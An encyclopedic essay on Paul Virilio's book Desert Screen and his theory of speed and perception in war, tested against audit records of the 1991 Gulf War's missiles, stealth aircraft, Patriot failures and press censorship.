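# Paul Virilio's Desert Screen and the 1991 Gulf War

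## How the book came about and the ideas it starts from

*Desert Screen* (2002) collects articles on the Gulf crisis and war of 1990–91 by Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French urbanist and theorist of technology. He wrote them for European newspapers as the crisis unfolded, following the war on television, and presents them as the reflections of an "attentive telespectator of a world war in miniature". His main claim is that satellites, radar and command networks had become more decisive in war than destructive weapons. He also claims that command was passing to systems that acted faster than human judgement, and that live television drew the public into the same system.

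Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and within days the United States began sending forces to Saudi Arabia. An American-led coalition started bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991. Its ground troops attacked on 24 February, and a ceasefire took effect on 28 February. After a foreword, the book follows these events in three dated parts.

| Part of the book | Date in its heading | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
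| Desert Shield | August 1990 | Invasion of Kuwait and coalition build-up |
| Desert Storm | January 1991 | Air war, ground offensive and ceasefire |
| Desert Screen | June 1991 | Aftermath |

The names Desert Shield and Desert Storm came from the American military. Virilio added "Desert Screen", a pun that also works in French, where an *écran* can be a surface to watch or something to hide behind. By June 1991 he had turned from Iraq to civilian life. Arjen Mulder and Michael Wetzel's *Virilio* (1992), a review for the magazine *Mediamatic*, summarises the last part of the book as claiming that civilian society was going through the same changes as the army, and that the viewer at home, like a general far from the front, would soon do everything from one spot.

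Virilio reprinted the articles as they had first appeared. Mulder and Wetzel credit him with honesty for this, since the book keeps the passages in which he believed false information. The dates in the headings matter a good deal for a reader today. One analysis by Virilio ran in the Berlin daily *die tageszeitung* on 21 January 1991, four days into the bombing, when anyone writing from Europe had little to go on but briefings and broadcasts.

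The dates also show how much Virilio had decided before the war. He calls the screen "the telescopic sight for a war" in a passage that Ian James (2007), in *Paul Virilio*, an introduction to his thought, quotes from the part headed August 1990, five months before the first air raid. According to Mulder and Wetzel, Virilio had written an unpublished article long before the crisis on the conflict between France and Libya in Chad, in which he predicted that the desert was the only place where anyone could still wage a world war. The Gulf War closely matched ideas he already held, which is a reason for some caution about how well it seemed to confirm them.

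Éditions Galilée in Paris published the French original, *L'Écran du désert*, in 1991. The biographical note *About Paul Virilio* lists Virilio as one of Galilée's editorial directors. Hanser published a German translation, *Krieg und Fernsehen* ("War and Television"), in 1993. James Der Derian, a scholar of international relations, included a chapter in English called "The Desert Screen" in his anthology *The Virilio Reader* (1998). Continuum published Michael Degener's English translation of the whole book, *Desert Screen: War at the Speed of Light*, in 2002, with a preface by Der Derian and an interview from 2000 in which Virilio reconsiders his analysis in the light of later wars. James quotes from the 2005 reissue in Continuum's Impacts series, and the quotations from the book below come from his study.

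### Virilio before 1991

Virilio had a Breton mother and an Italian communist father. According to a review in New Left Review, the German invasion of 1940 separated him from his family, and he spent the occupation as an evacuee in Nantes. In a 1997 interview with Der Derian, he remembered hearing on the radio that the Germans were in Orléans, then hearing them in the street outside ten minutes later. British and American bombers later wrecked Nantes. He said that a city is as permanent as the Alps to a child, and that he had seen one razed in a single raid. He also said, "War was my university." He trained as a craftsman in stained glass and worked with Matisse. In the 1960s he studied military architecture and built a bunker-shaped church at Nevers. After the revolt of May 1968, the students of the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris asked for him as a professor, and he taught there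 until the late 1990s. His first book, *Bunker Archeology* (1975), combined essays with photographs of the concrete blockhouses Nazi Germany built along the Atlantic coast. *War and Cinema*, the book closest in subject to *Desert Screen*, followed in 1984.

### Speed and the supply of images

Dromology, from the Greek *dromos* (a race or racecourse), is Virilio's name for the study of speed and how it shapes war, politics and society. James notes that speed here means relative movement, so dromology covers slowing an enemy down as well as outrunning him. Virilio identifies attack with acceleration and defence with trying to block movement. On this view, a wall serves to delay people, and military engineers have spent centuries finding faster ways over, through or around it. Whoever can cross and survey a territory fastest is best placed to hold it. In *Bunker Archeology* he therefore wrote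 of a "hierarchy of speeds" in the history of societies.

Virilio told Der Derian that he had begun with what he called metabolic speed, that of horses and human bodies, and had gone on to the technological speed of railways and aircraft. These speeds are all relative, since a better machine can always go faster. Virilio calls the speed of light, at which electromagnetic waves travel, absolute because nothing can exceed it. He thought acceleration had reached its limit with radio, radar and television.

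Virilio can get from dromology to his conclusions about the Gulf only if he also assumes that seeing and giving orders have come to matter more than striking. A train or a bomber carries people and explosives, whereas a radio wave carries only a signal. In 1991 a commander could see a target or send an order at the speed of light, but bombs still travelled far more slowly, and the coalition needed months to bring its tanks to Saudi Arabia.

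*Desert Screen* builds on an idea from Virilio's earlier book *War and Cinema*, the "logistics of perception". The term refers to supplying an army with images and information, which he considers as necessary as fuel and ammunition. For most of history, armies watched the enemy from high places. The account he gave Der Derian begins with the hill, the tower and the telescope, moves to the bombardier over Europe in the Second World War, and ends with video and the reconnaissance satellite. At each stage, the area that can be watched grows, and the battlefield grows with it. Virilio explained the phrase "a world war in miniature" in the same way. The fighting in 1991 was local, but the coalition needed satellites monitoring the globe to win it, and television showed it to the whole world.

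His detailed example is the First World War. James explains that gunners had once aimed a cannon along a direct line of sight, but the new artillery fired at enemies too far away for its crews to see, so they worked from map coordinates and calculated trajectories. Aerial photography and film supplied the missing view. As one indication of the change, Virilio cites French production of optical glass for rangefinders, periscopes and camera lenses, which rose from 40 tonnes a year to 140 during the war.

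Virilio puts propaganda and terror in the same category. "There is no war without representation," he wrote, meaning that an army also fights by controlling what its enemy sees and fears. He described the Allied night raids on European cities as a show of light and sound that confused a frightened population. But a burning city affects the minds of those who watch it, whereas an aerial reconnaissance photograph helps a gunner hit a target, so evidence that armies depend on such photographs does not establish the power of spectacle. The same difficulty arises in *Desert Screen*, which uses the word "screen" for both the monitor in a command centre and the television in a living room.

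### City and war

In the foreword to *Desert Screen*, Virilio argues that neither war nor the city would be what it is without the other. He writes, "The city, the polis, is constitutive of the form of conflict called WAR", and adds that war is in turn constitutive of the city.

James reconstructs the reasoning from Virilio's earlier books, chiefly *Popular Defense and Ecological Struggles* (1978). Virilio supposes that early human groups fought without much of a plan, hiding, moving about and using the landscape as they found it. In his account, war proper begins when somebody prepares the ground in advance, for instance by settling on a hilltop or putting up a palisade to slow attackers down. Such defences gather people into one place, and that settlement becomes the *polis*, the Greek city-state from which the word "politics" comes. Most writers on the origin of cities start from trade,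 and Virilio told the critic Sylvère Lotringer that his was the minority view. He also reversed the usual order of explanation, arguing that the effort of supplying armies came first and gave ordinary economic life its shape.

Half of this is close to true by definition. If "war" means fighting over ground that someone has prepared, it cannot be older than the preparation. The other half, that defence brought people together in cities before trade did, is plausible as Virilio tells it, but a claim about the distant past needs archaeological evidence. James, a sympathetic reader, calls the history speculative and grants that Virilio's broadest statements about war look like sweeping generalisations when taken alone.

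*Desert Screen* requires only that the way a society prepares for war affects the way it governs itself, so that a change in weapons is also a political event. Virilio uses this premise to connect military technology such as radar to democracy. He writes that the unique merit of the Gulf War was that of "summoning us to respond politically to the challenge of real time". Real time is transmission so fast that people see an event, or act on it, as it happens, with no delay for reflection. Virilio worries that argument and deliberation, which he considers essential to politics, need that delay.

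### Land, sea, air and a fourth front

Virilio tells the history of warfare as a succession of fronts. On land, armies fight over sites and cities, and walls and frontiers shape the fighting. At sea, no one can fight without ships. In the interview with Der Derian, he therefore separates geopolitics, which depends on territory, from geostrategy, which depends on a technical means and began with navies. He groups the Iraqi desert with the sea because it is flat and open and offers few places to hide. He contrasts it with Bosnia, also at war in the 1990s, where the broken terrain favoured guerrillas and an operation like Desert Storm would not have worked. The distinction helps to explain his old prediction about Chad, because an army with satellites and aircraft can use nearly everything it has in a desert.

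The air became a front with the bombing of cities. Aircraft had dropped bombs in the First World War, but James follows Virilio in treating the Second as the turning point, when both sides made civilian populations and industry regular targets. Virilio uses the bunkers of the Atlantic coast as an emblem of this change. The Germans built them to stop a landing, but they were of little use against aircraft flying over them to the cities behind. A fortified frontier could no longer protect the people living inside it, and Virilio concluded that the frontier had also lost much of its political meaning. James concedes that this may be a lot of significance to give "a collection of poured concrete blocks".

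Nuclear weapons extended the same insecurity into peacetime. Virilio maintained that the Second World War had never ended, because deterrence kept civilians under the threat that bombing had introduced. He described the peace of deterrence as "Total War pursued by other means", adapting the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's description of war as the continuation of politics by other means. In their 1982 conversations in *Pure War*, Virilio and Lotringer discussed the resulting condition, in which permanent preparation for war erases the line between war and peace. Pure war does not require a battle. The people who design weapons and plan their use make the decisions that matter, and chance on the battlefield, which had always troubled generals, largely disappears.

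The Gulf War fits this idea awkwardly, because it was an open war with a clear beginning and end, fought as the Cold War was ending. The preparation for it fits much better. Mulder and Wetzel, summarizing what the book says about the months before the bombing, describe how the United States moved satellites from above the Soviet Union to the Gulf region and reprogrammed cruise missiles whose stored maps had covered the Eastern bloc. By this account, the coalition redirected a military apparatus that had stood ready against one enemy for decades to another within half a year.

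The foreword to *Desert Screen* adds a fourth front to those of land, sea and air, "the front of the weapons of communication", by which Virilio means the field of electromagnetic signals and information. This front connects his earlier thinking about speed and about military images, because signals travel at what he calls absolute speed and carry the images on which armies have come to depend. He ranks it above the other three. This is a claim about what decided the war in Iraq, and it can be checked against what the coalition's weapons and command systems did.

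## Electronic warfare and automated weapons

Virilio bases his ranking of the fourth front on how the campaign unfolded, which Mulder and Wetzel retrace in their review. The satellites that the United States had moved to the Gulf could map the ground to within a metre, possibly 30 centimetres, and supplied the terrain data for the reprogrammed cruise missiles. By January 1991, satellites and radar aircraft could listen to all Iraqi radio traffic and jam both it and Iraqi radar. The raids began only then. Stealth aircraft, which ground radar detected too late, dropped laser-guided bombs. The coalition first destroyed the communication centres in Baghdad, then attacked Iraq's supply lines. Aircraft and satellites sent information to a command centre under the Pentagon, and new orders went back to the front almost in real time.

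By this account, Iraq had become completely visible and the coalition practically invisible before the first bomb fell. The review gives Virilio's reasoning as "If you are visible, you are lost." He concludes that weapons of destruction had become strategically less important than communication weapons, meaning the satellites, radar, jammers and command networks that expose an enemy and conceal one's own side.

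*Desert Screen* puts the same conclusion in terms of speed. Virilio describes the fourth front as "cancelling all military power over both the earth and sky". In what he calls "total electronic war", a commander who can locate the enemy and relay orders instantly can respond to a manoeuvre while it is still under way. Virilio says that real time dominates "real space", where armies gain an advantage by changing position.

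A modern air force depends on its sensors and networks, since a bomb is of little use without a target. This does not show that information matters more than explosives, just as an army's dependence on fuel does not show that fuel matters more than tanks. To rank information above explosives, Virilio needs evidence that information decided the war's outcome, and in 1991 he had little except the coalition's early figures.

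### Cruise missiles and their maps

The most striking of those figures is that 51 of 52 cruise missiles landed within 30 centimetres of their targets after flying 1,300 kilometres. US Navy ships and submarines fired the Tomahawk, the main cruise missile of the war. *Cruise Missiles* (1995), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing agency of the US Congress, explains how the Tomahawk navigated. Planners stored a profile of the ground's height along the route in the missile's computer. During the flight, a radar altimeter measured the ground below, and the computer compared these measurements with the stored profile and corrected the course. Close to the target, an optical sensor scanned the ground, and the computer reduced the picture to black and white contrasts and matched it against stored images.

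The navy launched 288 Tomahawks during the war, so the 52 must have been an early batch. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still estimated that 85 per cent had hit. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War's Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis* reported that people with access to the classified data put the figure at slightly more than half. The Center for Naval Analyses calculated that 80 and 90 per cent of the missiles hit in the first two sorties. By the third, fewer than half did, apparently because the Iraqis had begun shooting them down.

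GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a long audit of the air campaign, omits the exact hit rate, which remains secret, but reports that about as many Tomahawks failed to arrive as hit. The analysts counted generously, recording a hit when a missile landed nearby if its fragments did even minor damage to the aim point. Virilio's figure works out at 98 per cent, the same as the share of Tomahawks that the Pentagon later reported as successful launches. Someone may have confused a successful launch with reaching the target, though the match could be chance.

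Some of the trouble came from the desert, whose openness Virilio thought ideal for an army with satellites. A missile that steers by the shape of the ground needs hills, and GAO found that planners had great difficulty working out routes over flat terrain. Iddon writes in *The Tomahawk Cruise Missile's Very First Mission Was Over Iran—in 1991* that the missiles needed mountains to navigate, and that the navy sent some of them across Iran. Because there were so few usable routes, missiles followed one another along the same path, and Iraqi gunners may have learned to wait for the next one. Planning a route took a long time, and nobody could change it after launch.

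### Jamming, stealth and the mass of bombs

The evidence better supports Virilio on electronic warfare, which means detecting, intercepting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar and radio. *Battle Scenes*, a study of how technology changed perception in the war, describes coalition forces collecting Iraqi emissions, jamming signals and dropping radar-reflecting aluminium and flares as decoys. It quotes the American general John Galvin as saying that Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf, had "effectively closed Saddam's eyes and ears".

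The casualty figures partly support this. GAO counted an average of 6.2 coalition aircraft lost or damaged per day in the first five days, and about 1.5 per day in the remaining 38. Attacks on Iraq's air defences had greatly weakened its radar-guided missiles by then, but during the first week commanders had also stopped most aircraft from flying low, where they were easier to hit. Radar jamming does not work against heat-seeking missiles. Portable missiles of this kind and anti-aircraft guns together caused four times as many casualties as radar-guided missiles, and low altitudes stayed dangerous until the end of the war.

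The record of the F-117, the stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad, is weaker evidence for stealth than it looks. Iraq did not shoot down or damage any F-117s, but they flew only at night and at medium altitude, where few aircraft of any kind were lost or damaged. Given the low casualty rate overall, GAO reckoned that a conventional aircraft flying the same number of missions would most probably have had no losses either. The Pentagon reported that 80 per cent of the F-117's bombs had hit. GAO put the chance of a planned strike hitting its target at between 41 and 60 per cent, because it also counted planned strikes in which the pilot never released a bomb and discounted hits that other data did not support.

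Iraq had not become completely visible either. The coalition had identified less than 15 per cent of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities by the end of the air campaign. Its hunt for mobile launchers of the Scud, the ballistic missile that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel, produced no confirmed kills. Bombing destroyed more than half of the command and supply targets, but Saddam Hussein could still direct and supply many of his forces when the air campaign ended. The Iraqis managed this with few or no electronic countermeasures, so an opponent that jammed back would have tested the fourth front harder.

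The strongest objection to Virilio's ranking is the quantity of ordinary explosive used. Of the munitions that coalition aircraft used, 92 per cent were unguided, although the guided 8 per cent made up about 84 per cent of the cost. American aircraft dropped a daily tonnage equal to 85 per cent of their average over Germany and Japan in the Second World War. GAO thought it would have been difficult or impossible to get the same results with a small number of guided weapons alone. After 38 days of bombing, the coalition still judged a ground offensive necessary.

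Guidance mattered most against small targets. CNA calculated that 60 per cent of laser-guided bombs aimed at bridges hit them, compared with fewer than one in 14 unguided bombs. A pilot could therefore do with a few laser-guided bombs what had once taken dozens of unguided ones, which is a large part of what Virilio noticed. According to the publisher's description of the English edition, Virilio saw the Gulf War as "the last industrial and the first information war". That phrase fits the figures better than his claim that the fourth front had cancelled the others.

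Supporters of the US Air Force disputed the auditors' conclusions. *GAO Launches a Dud*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's reply to GAO's 1996 summary, objected to the impression that stealth aircraft and guided weapons had done no better than older, cheaper ones. GAO acknowledged that the combat performance of some advanced systems "may well have been unprecedented". The dispute is about how much each weapon contributed, not about the proportion of bombs that were unguided.

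### Smoke and hidden damage

In *Bunker Archeology* Virilio had written that an army must "see all and hear all and know all" and also create "masks and screens" of its own. He interpreted Iraq's behaviour the same way. Traditional camouflage hid troops from an enemy facing them, whereas Iraq had to hide from observers overhead. According to Mulder and Wetzel, he saw the burning of Kuwait's oil wells as an attempt to create an artificial night that would block the view from above. He called this ecological warfare and predicted that news from the front would continue long after the war as weather reports.

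GAO found that smoke impeded the coalition's infrared and optical sensors and the lasers that guided its bombs. Pilots could still drop unguided bombs by radar, but less accurately. Cloud, dust and humidity caused the same problems, and GAO counted almost 350 strikes that F-117 pilots abandoned because of bad weather alone. Virilio was right that an army dependent on sensors is vulnerable to anything that blocks them, but this does not establish why Iraq lit the fires. Burning the wells also ruined Kuwait's main source of income.

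Virilio conceded one victory to Saddam Hussein, who in his view had made the damage from the bombing invisible. After every raid, Iraq turned out to have enough aircraft, helicopters, anti-aircraft guns and Scuds left. Later studies confirm that the coalition often did not know what it had destroyed. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency assessed the damage at only 357 of the 862 strategic targets that GAO analysed, and commanders often received assessments too late.

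Some of the equipment had survived because nobody had hit it. The CIA found that more than 70 per cent of the tanks in three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite troops, were intact when the ground offensive began. Slow and incomplete American assessment explains much of the surprise, with no need to assume an Iraqi trick. That assessment is also hard to reconcile with Virilio's claim that Iraq had become transparent before the war started.

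### Machines that see and decide

Virilio's argument about automation starts from the "vision machine", his term for a device that registers and interprets images without a human observer, and the title of a book he published in 1988. In *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, a 2000 conversation with Armitage about the previous year's war in Kosovo, he applied the idea to cruise missiles. He calls them "flying cameras" whose results a computer interprets, and speaks of "sightless vision", or vision without looking. This is a fair description of the Tomahawk's final approach, though the missile only compared contrasts with a stored picture and could not find a target that had moved.

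In his articles of 1990–91, Virilio writes that the control monitor is replacing the military communiqué and the press. He argues that when both sides can detect an attack instantly, whoever stops to think loses the chance to respond, so reflex replaces judgement. He therefore expects military and scientific logistics to "prevail over strategic doctrines and truly political arguments". On this view, people still make choices, but they make them beforehand, when they design and program the system.

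Politics still played a part in the Gulf campaign. The navy fired no Tomahawks after 1 February because Schwarzkopf approved no more strikes. According to GAO, Washington may have found television coverage of daylight strikes on central Baghdad unacceptable, or commanders may have thought the missiles too expensive for their small warheads. In either case, people weighed the consequences over several days and stopped using a weapon that Virilio took as a model of automated war.

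The theorist Manuel De Landa distinguishes machines in an advisory role, which give information to a human operator, from machines in an executive role, which make the decision themselves. *Battle Scenes* borrows this distinction and puts the smart weapons of the Gulf War in the advisory group. That label fits a laser-guided bomb, which needs someone to choose the target and aim the beam, better than it fits the Patriot.

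### The Patriot and the failure at Dhahran

The Patriot was an American anti-aircraft missile that the army had adapted to shoot down ballistic missiles such as the Scud. In an interview published some years after the war, Virilio told Der Derian that Patriots "were commanded from the Pentagon and from a satellite". The claim develops ideas from his 1991 book. Mulder and Wetzel cite the Patriots' response to Scuds as a striking example of the near-instant command that Virilio attributes to the Pentagon.

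Virilio was right about the satellite's importance but wrong about its function. *Battle Scenes* describes warning satellites 22,300 miles above the equator, whose infrared telescopes could detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within seconds of launch. These satellites gave warning but did not steer the Patriot. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), each battery had its own radar, eight launchers and a control station from which its crew ran the missiles, manually or automatically. A coordination centre controlled the batteries and linked them to higher command. The tracking and firing took place in Saudi Arabia or Israel.

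The corrected account fits Virilio's views on automation better than his own version does. A Scud flew at about 3,750 miles an hour, which left little time for consultation. Operators set in advance what kinds of object the software should intercept, and the computer then determined whether an object on the radar was a Scud within range. In automatic operation, the computer came close to the executive role De Landa describes.

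The army lowered its early claims for the Patriot's success. *High Tech Weapons in Desert Storm*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the initial claimed success rate at 96 per cent. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* reports that the army later cut its figures from more than 80 per cent to 70 in Saudi Arabia, and from 50 to 40 in Israel. The cuts came after Ted Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that even careful television viewers could see some supposed kills miss.

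The best-documented failure can be used to test Virilio's thesis, though it is not his own example. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the air base did not fire, a fault GAO traced to the way the battery's computer handled time.

When the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the object should appear next and ignored everything outside that area, known as the range gate. The prediction depended on the object's speed and on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, so each conversion came out slightly too low, and the error grew with the count.

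| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The range gate shifts by the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, about 2,000 metres per second in GAO's figures. After 100 hours of operation, the error is 0.3433 seconds and the shift is 687 metres. A target would fall outside the gate after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar was searching for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

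The crew may have known that the missile was coming. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a newsgroup post summarising an *Aviation Week* article, mentions a warning by voice and data, although the system did not display the Scud. The account is second-hand, and it attributes the failure to the Scud's unusual speed, whereas GAO later attributed it to the clock. If the detail about the warning is correct, it is strong evidence for Virilio, because communications had worked but the crew still depended on a computer that had discarded the target, and they had no time to find out why.

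Speed alone did not remove human judgement from the outcome at Dhahran. The Patriot's designers had expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. On 11 February the army received Israeli data showing that the range gate drifted after eight hours of running. Officials assumed that other crews did not run the system that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software had to travel by air and road, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, and the army had two weeks to tell its crews to do this.

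Virilio set out most of his theory of such failures after 1991. He told Der Derian that "to invent the train is to invent derailment", meaning that every technology brings its own accident. A derailment happens in one place, but he thought information technology would produce accidents everywhere at once, and took stock market crashes driven by automated trading as the nearest example. By 2000 he was calling this the "integral accident". In Virilio and Armitage, he says that the automation of warfare has "come a long way" since the Gulf War, and describes the Asian financial crisis and the war in Kosovo as preludes to the integral accident. He expects this accident to replace war as the continuation of politics by other means.

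Dhahran was a local accident by this definition, because the failure of one battery did not spread to the other five defending the area. However, every Patriot with the old software had the same flaw and would have lost its targets if its crew had left it running for more than about 20 hours.

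## Live television and what viewers could see

Television viewers watched Scud and Patriot missiles almost live, and Virilio counted those viewers as part of the war. According to Mulder and Wetzel, he thought the Pentagon controlled what the public saw with the same strategy it used against Iraqi communications. He still held this view nine years later, when he said in Virilio and Armitage that military deception is aimed at the enemy, the enemy's possible supporters and, through radio and television, the general public.

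Virilio argues that a live broadcast reaches the public as fast as it reaches journalists, so journalists have no time to turn the information into news. A written report passes through several people before it is read, and each of them can question whether it is true. He told Der Derian that writing always belongs to "deferred time", which conflicts with the live image. Any information broadcast live may therefore be false, and because a government that regards information as a weapon can defend itself with disinformation, viewers who know this can no longer trust what they see.

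Journalists near the fighting had the same trouble. On the second night of the war, scores of them sat in gas masks in the basement of a Saudi hotel, listening to a distant broadcast that said someone had used nerve gas in the region. The Los Angeles Times' *Pool Reporting* (1991) describes each of them wondering whether the gas was coming their way, though there was no gas. Paul Patton recalls a similar moment in his introduction to *The Gulf War did not take place* (1995), his translation of the French theorist Jean Baudrillard's essays on the war. CNN, the American 24-hour news channel, crossed live to reporters in the Gulf, who admitted that they were watching CNN to find out what was happening.

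However, two of the most effective deceptions of the war did not depend on live television. One was a fake amphibious landing. According to a newspaper account of Schwarzkopf's 27 February briefing, quoted in Weber's *The Media and the War* (1991), the military had leaked information about the landing to reporters. Their coverage encouraged the Iraqis to fortify the coast of Kuwait, while the main attack came far to the west. The other was a story that Iraqi soldiers had taken Kuwaiti babies out of incubators and left them to die. Patton notes that the witness who told it to a human rights caucus in Congress was the Kuwaiti ambassador's daughter, coached by a public relations firm. She spoke months before the bombing, so journalists had time to check her story, but they also needed a reason to doubt her and evidence from occupied Kuwait, which was hard to get.

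### A live war without images

Virilio calls the Gulf War both the first live war and a "war without images". Both descriptions can be true, because a broadcast can reach viewers live and still show them little. After the televised Romanian revolution of 1989, people expected to watch this war as it happened. In Mulder and Wetzel's summary, viewers got evasive press conferences and fragments that looked like video games.

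In CNN's most famous broadcast, Bernard Shaw, John Holliman and Peter Arnett reported the start of the bombing of Baghdad from a hotel suite, by voice alone. They could describe flashes and explosions but could not tell what the bombs had hit. CNN stayed when Iraq expelled most other Western correspondents. Iraq later let foreign broadcasters transmit live pictures, subject to Iraqi censorship. Baudrillard compared CNN to a stethoscope that was held to the war's supposed heart but picked up only confused and contradictory symptoms.

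The best-known pictures came from cameras on the weapons. In a lecture on 24 January 1991, Weber analysed the film from a camera in a missile's nose. A building grows in the cross-hairs until the viewer can make out walls and doors, and at impact the screen goes blank. Weber observes that the camera is part of the weapon, since the military uses it to guide the missile and to plan the next strike. Viewers at home see the same footage but learn much less from it, because it ends at the wall and doesn't show the people behind it. This shared footage is the best support for Virilio's habit of using one word for the military monitor and the household television.

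The public saw this film in recordings that officers chose and played at briefings, not live. On 30 January Schwarzkopf showed a laser-guided bomb destroying a bridge just after a vehicle had crossed, and called the driver the luckiest man in Iraq. Genuine film like this could still give a false idea of the bombing, because it did not show how many laser-guided bombs missed, or the unguided bombs that made up most of the coalition's munitions.

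Broadcasters filled the gap with computer graphics of imagined battles. They also reported on their own difficulties. *Controlling the Press*, a study of the coverage, lists several news magazine headlines about censorship and CNN's success.

### The press pools

A press pool is a small group of reporters whose material is shared with all other media. *Press coverage*, a summary by the American documentary series Frontline, traces the military's pool system to officers who blamed the media for the defeat in Vietnam. In the Gulf, a military escort accompanied every pool, and the military reviewed what the reporters wrote and filmed. *Controlling the Press* adds that escorts could stop an interview or a photograph on the spot if they thought it might break the rules.

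Counts of the journalists differ, but in each of them no more than about one in six reached the troops. Three days into the bombing, the Los Angeles Times counted 99 pool reporters with combat forces, out of about 700 journalists accredited by the military. In *The Press and the Persian Gulf War*, Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams puts the total at nearly 1,400 just before the ground offensive, with 131 alongside army and marine units on the ground. American Heritage's *The Media and the Military* reports 1,800 accredited and fewer than 300 allowed into the field.

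Williams denies that the review was censorship. The rules covered matters such as future operations, troop locations and missing aircraft, and news organisations ultimately decided whether to publish. Of the 1,351 print reports that pool reporters wrote, field officers referred five to Washington, and an editor agreed to change one.

These figures don't account for delays. According to the Los Angeles Times, a pool report took many hours, and sometimes two days, to reach the press centre. Veteran reporters advised newcomers to buy portable typewriters and make four copies of everything, one for the military courier and the others for supply planes or passing truck drivers. Most pool reports on the first raids arrived a full day after the live accounts from Baghdad, by which time many Americans had turned their attention to the Scuds falling on Israel. Malcolm Browne of the New York Times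 wrote a story about the F-117 that went through a censor in the Gulf. The Pentagon then held it up, and it never reached the press centre. Williams concedes that some stories arrived days late.

The press pools seem to contradict Virilio's claim that real time now rules, because censorship and editing both take time. They show at least that fast technology does not abolish delay. Reporters had brought satellite telephones and laptops to the desert, but the military made them wait for a courier. The military could have chosen a different policy; reporters in Vietnam had moved about much more freely.

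The pools also show how the military used speed to its advantage. Commanders received information almost in real time, and officers gave televised briefings that went straight into people's homes. The reporters who might have confirmed or contradicted those officers worked in deferred time. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, said in a 1995 interview quoted by AJR, a journalism magazine, that he could not be confident his side of the story would be told if all information had to pass through the press. Williams notes that live television and radio reports were exempt from review. Much of the live reporting came from Saudi cities far from the front, where cameras could reveal little.

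Virilio mentioned the censorship to Der Derian, so he did not think live television showed everything. His account of the war works better as a claim about who controls delay than as a claim that delay has disappeared. Even Williams's defence of the pools supports the first claim. Iraqi commanders could watch American news, and a live report of the coalition's move into the desert west of Kuwait would have warned them. By Virilio's reasoning, an army that depends on surprise cannot let television show where it is.

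At least one network, like the military, kept pictures from viewers. Jon Alpert, a reporter who had worked for NBC for twelve years, returned from Iraq with film of areas that American bombs had devastated. According to *Controlling the Press*, the network's president refused to broadcast it and barred him from further work there. Some reporters worked outside the pools. Bob Simon's CBS crew left their escorts, and the Iraqis captured them. Another CBS team, travelling with the front-line troops, sent live pictures from Kuwait City the day before the coalition's forces arrived.

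### The general and the viewer

Polar inertia is Virilio's name for the state of someone who acts or watches at a distance without moving. In Mulder and Wetzel's account of the book, a general might as well stay at home, since he can receive all the information he needs and send his orders from there. The viewer in the living room is in a similar position. Television had let people see at a distance, and Virilio expected "tele-action" to let them act at a distance too, so that they could shop, bank, hold meetings and even be tourists through a screen.

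The parallel between the general and the television viewer works well for their posture but less well for their power. A general uses the screen to see the results of orders and to help decide the next ones, whereas someone watching the bombing of Baghdad could change the channel but not influence the bombing. Viewers who bank from home can act through their screens, but only on their own affairs. The coalition's forces were also far from inert, since half a million Americans went to the Gulf and whole divisions crossed the desert.

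Virilio found a closer match for his ideas in the Kosovo war. In Virilio and Armitage, he says that polar inertia had by then spread to the soldiers, who mostly stayed in barracks while aircraft did the fighting. He says an army now occupies territory only after the fighting ends. He adds that war at a distance is very weak against terrorism, because a person who plants a bomb can walk away.

Mulder and Wetzel think the whole book centres on a political question, "can inertia be democratised?" By inertia they mean the power to be present everywhere and to respond at once, which the Pentagon had and the public did not. Television let the public be present everywhere, or appeared to, but gave them no more say in decisions about the war.

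They also ask whether democracy can do without the categories of truth and lie, now that "actual" and "virtual" have replaced them. They do not define the new pair in their review, but the French *actuel* usually means "current", which suggests one reading. A live picture is current whether or not it gives a true account. If people judge a report by how current it is, they may never ask whether it is true, and voters who cannot tell true reports from false ones cannot hold a government to account.

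The Gulf War gives this worry some support. In a poll quoted in *Controlling the Press*, 88 per cent of respondents called censorship necessary under the circumstances, and only 19 per cent said they were not getting enough information. It is reasonable to accept secrecy that protects soldiers, but the respondents could not easily judge how much they were missing.

The decision to go to war was slow. More than five months passed between the invasion of Kuwait and the first air raid, and both the UN Security Council and the US Congress voted on the use of force. Television may also have restrained the coalition. Patton argues that film of aircraft bombing retreating Iraqi troops was fundamental to the decision to stop fighting, because officials feared its effect on the public. If he is right, the government still answered to public opinion, but officials were reacting to pictures and guessing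 how people would respond, with little of the deliberation that Virilio wanted to protect.

### Did the war take place?

Baudrillard wrote his three essays before, during and after the fighting. The first, "The Gulf War will not take place", appeared in the newspaper *Libération* on 4 January 1991, less than two weeks before the bombing began. In its postscript, he called the essay a "stupid gamble". In the second he asked whether the war was really taking place, and in the third, written after the ceasefire, he said that it had not. Galilée, also Virilio's publisher, published the essays as a book in May.

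Baudrillard acknowledges the bombing and writes of 100,000 Iraqi dead, but he claims that these events were not a war, which he defines as a destructive contest between two adversaries who confront each other. In his view, the Americans had won before they began and attacked an enemy they hardly saw. He thought that decades of nuclear deterrence had made war in the old sense impossible, leaving a programmed operation and a television spectacle that took the place of the real event. Patton points out that the linguist Noam Chomsky, a critic of this style of theory, also questioned the word "war", arguing that a war needs two sides shooting at each other.

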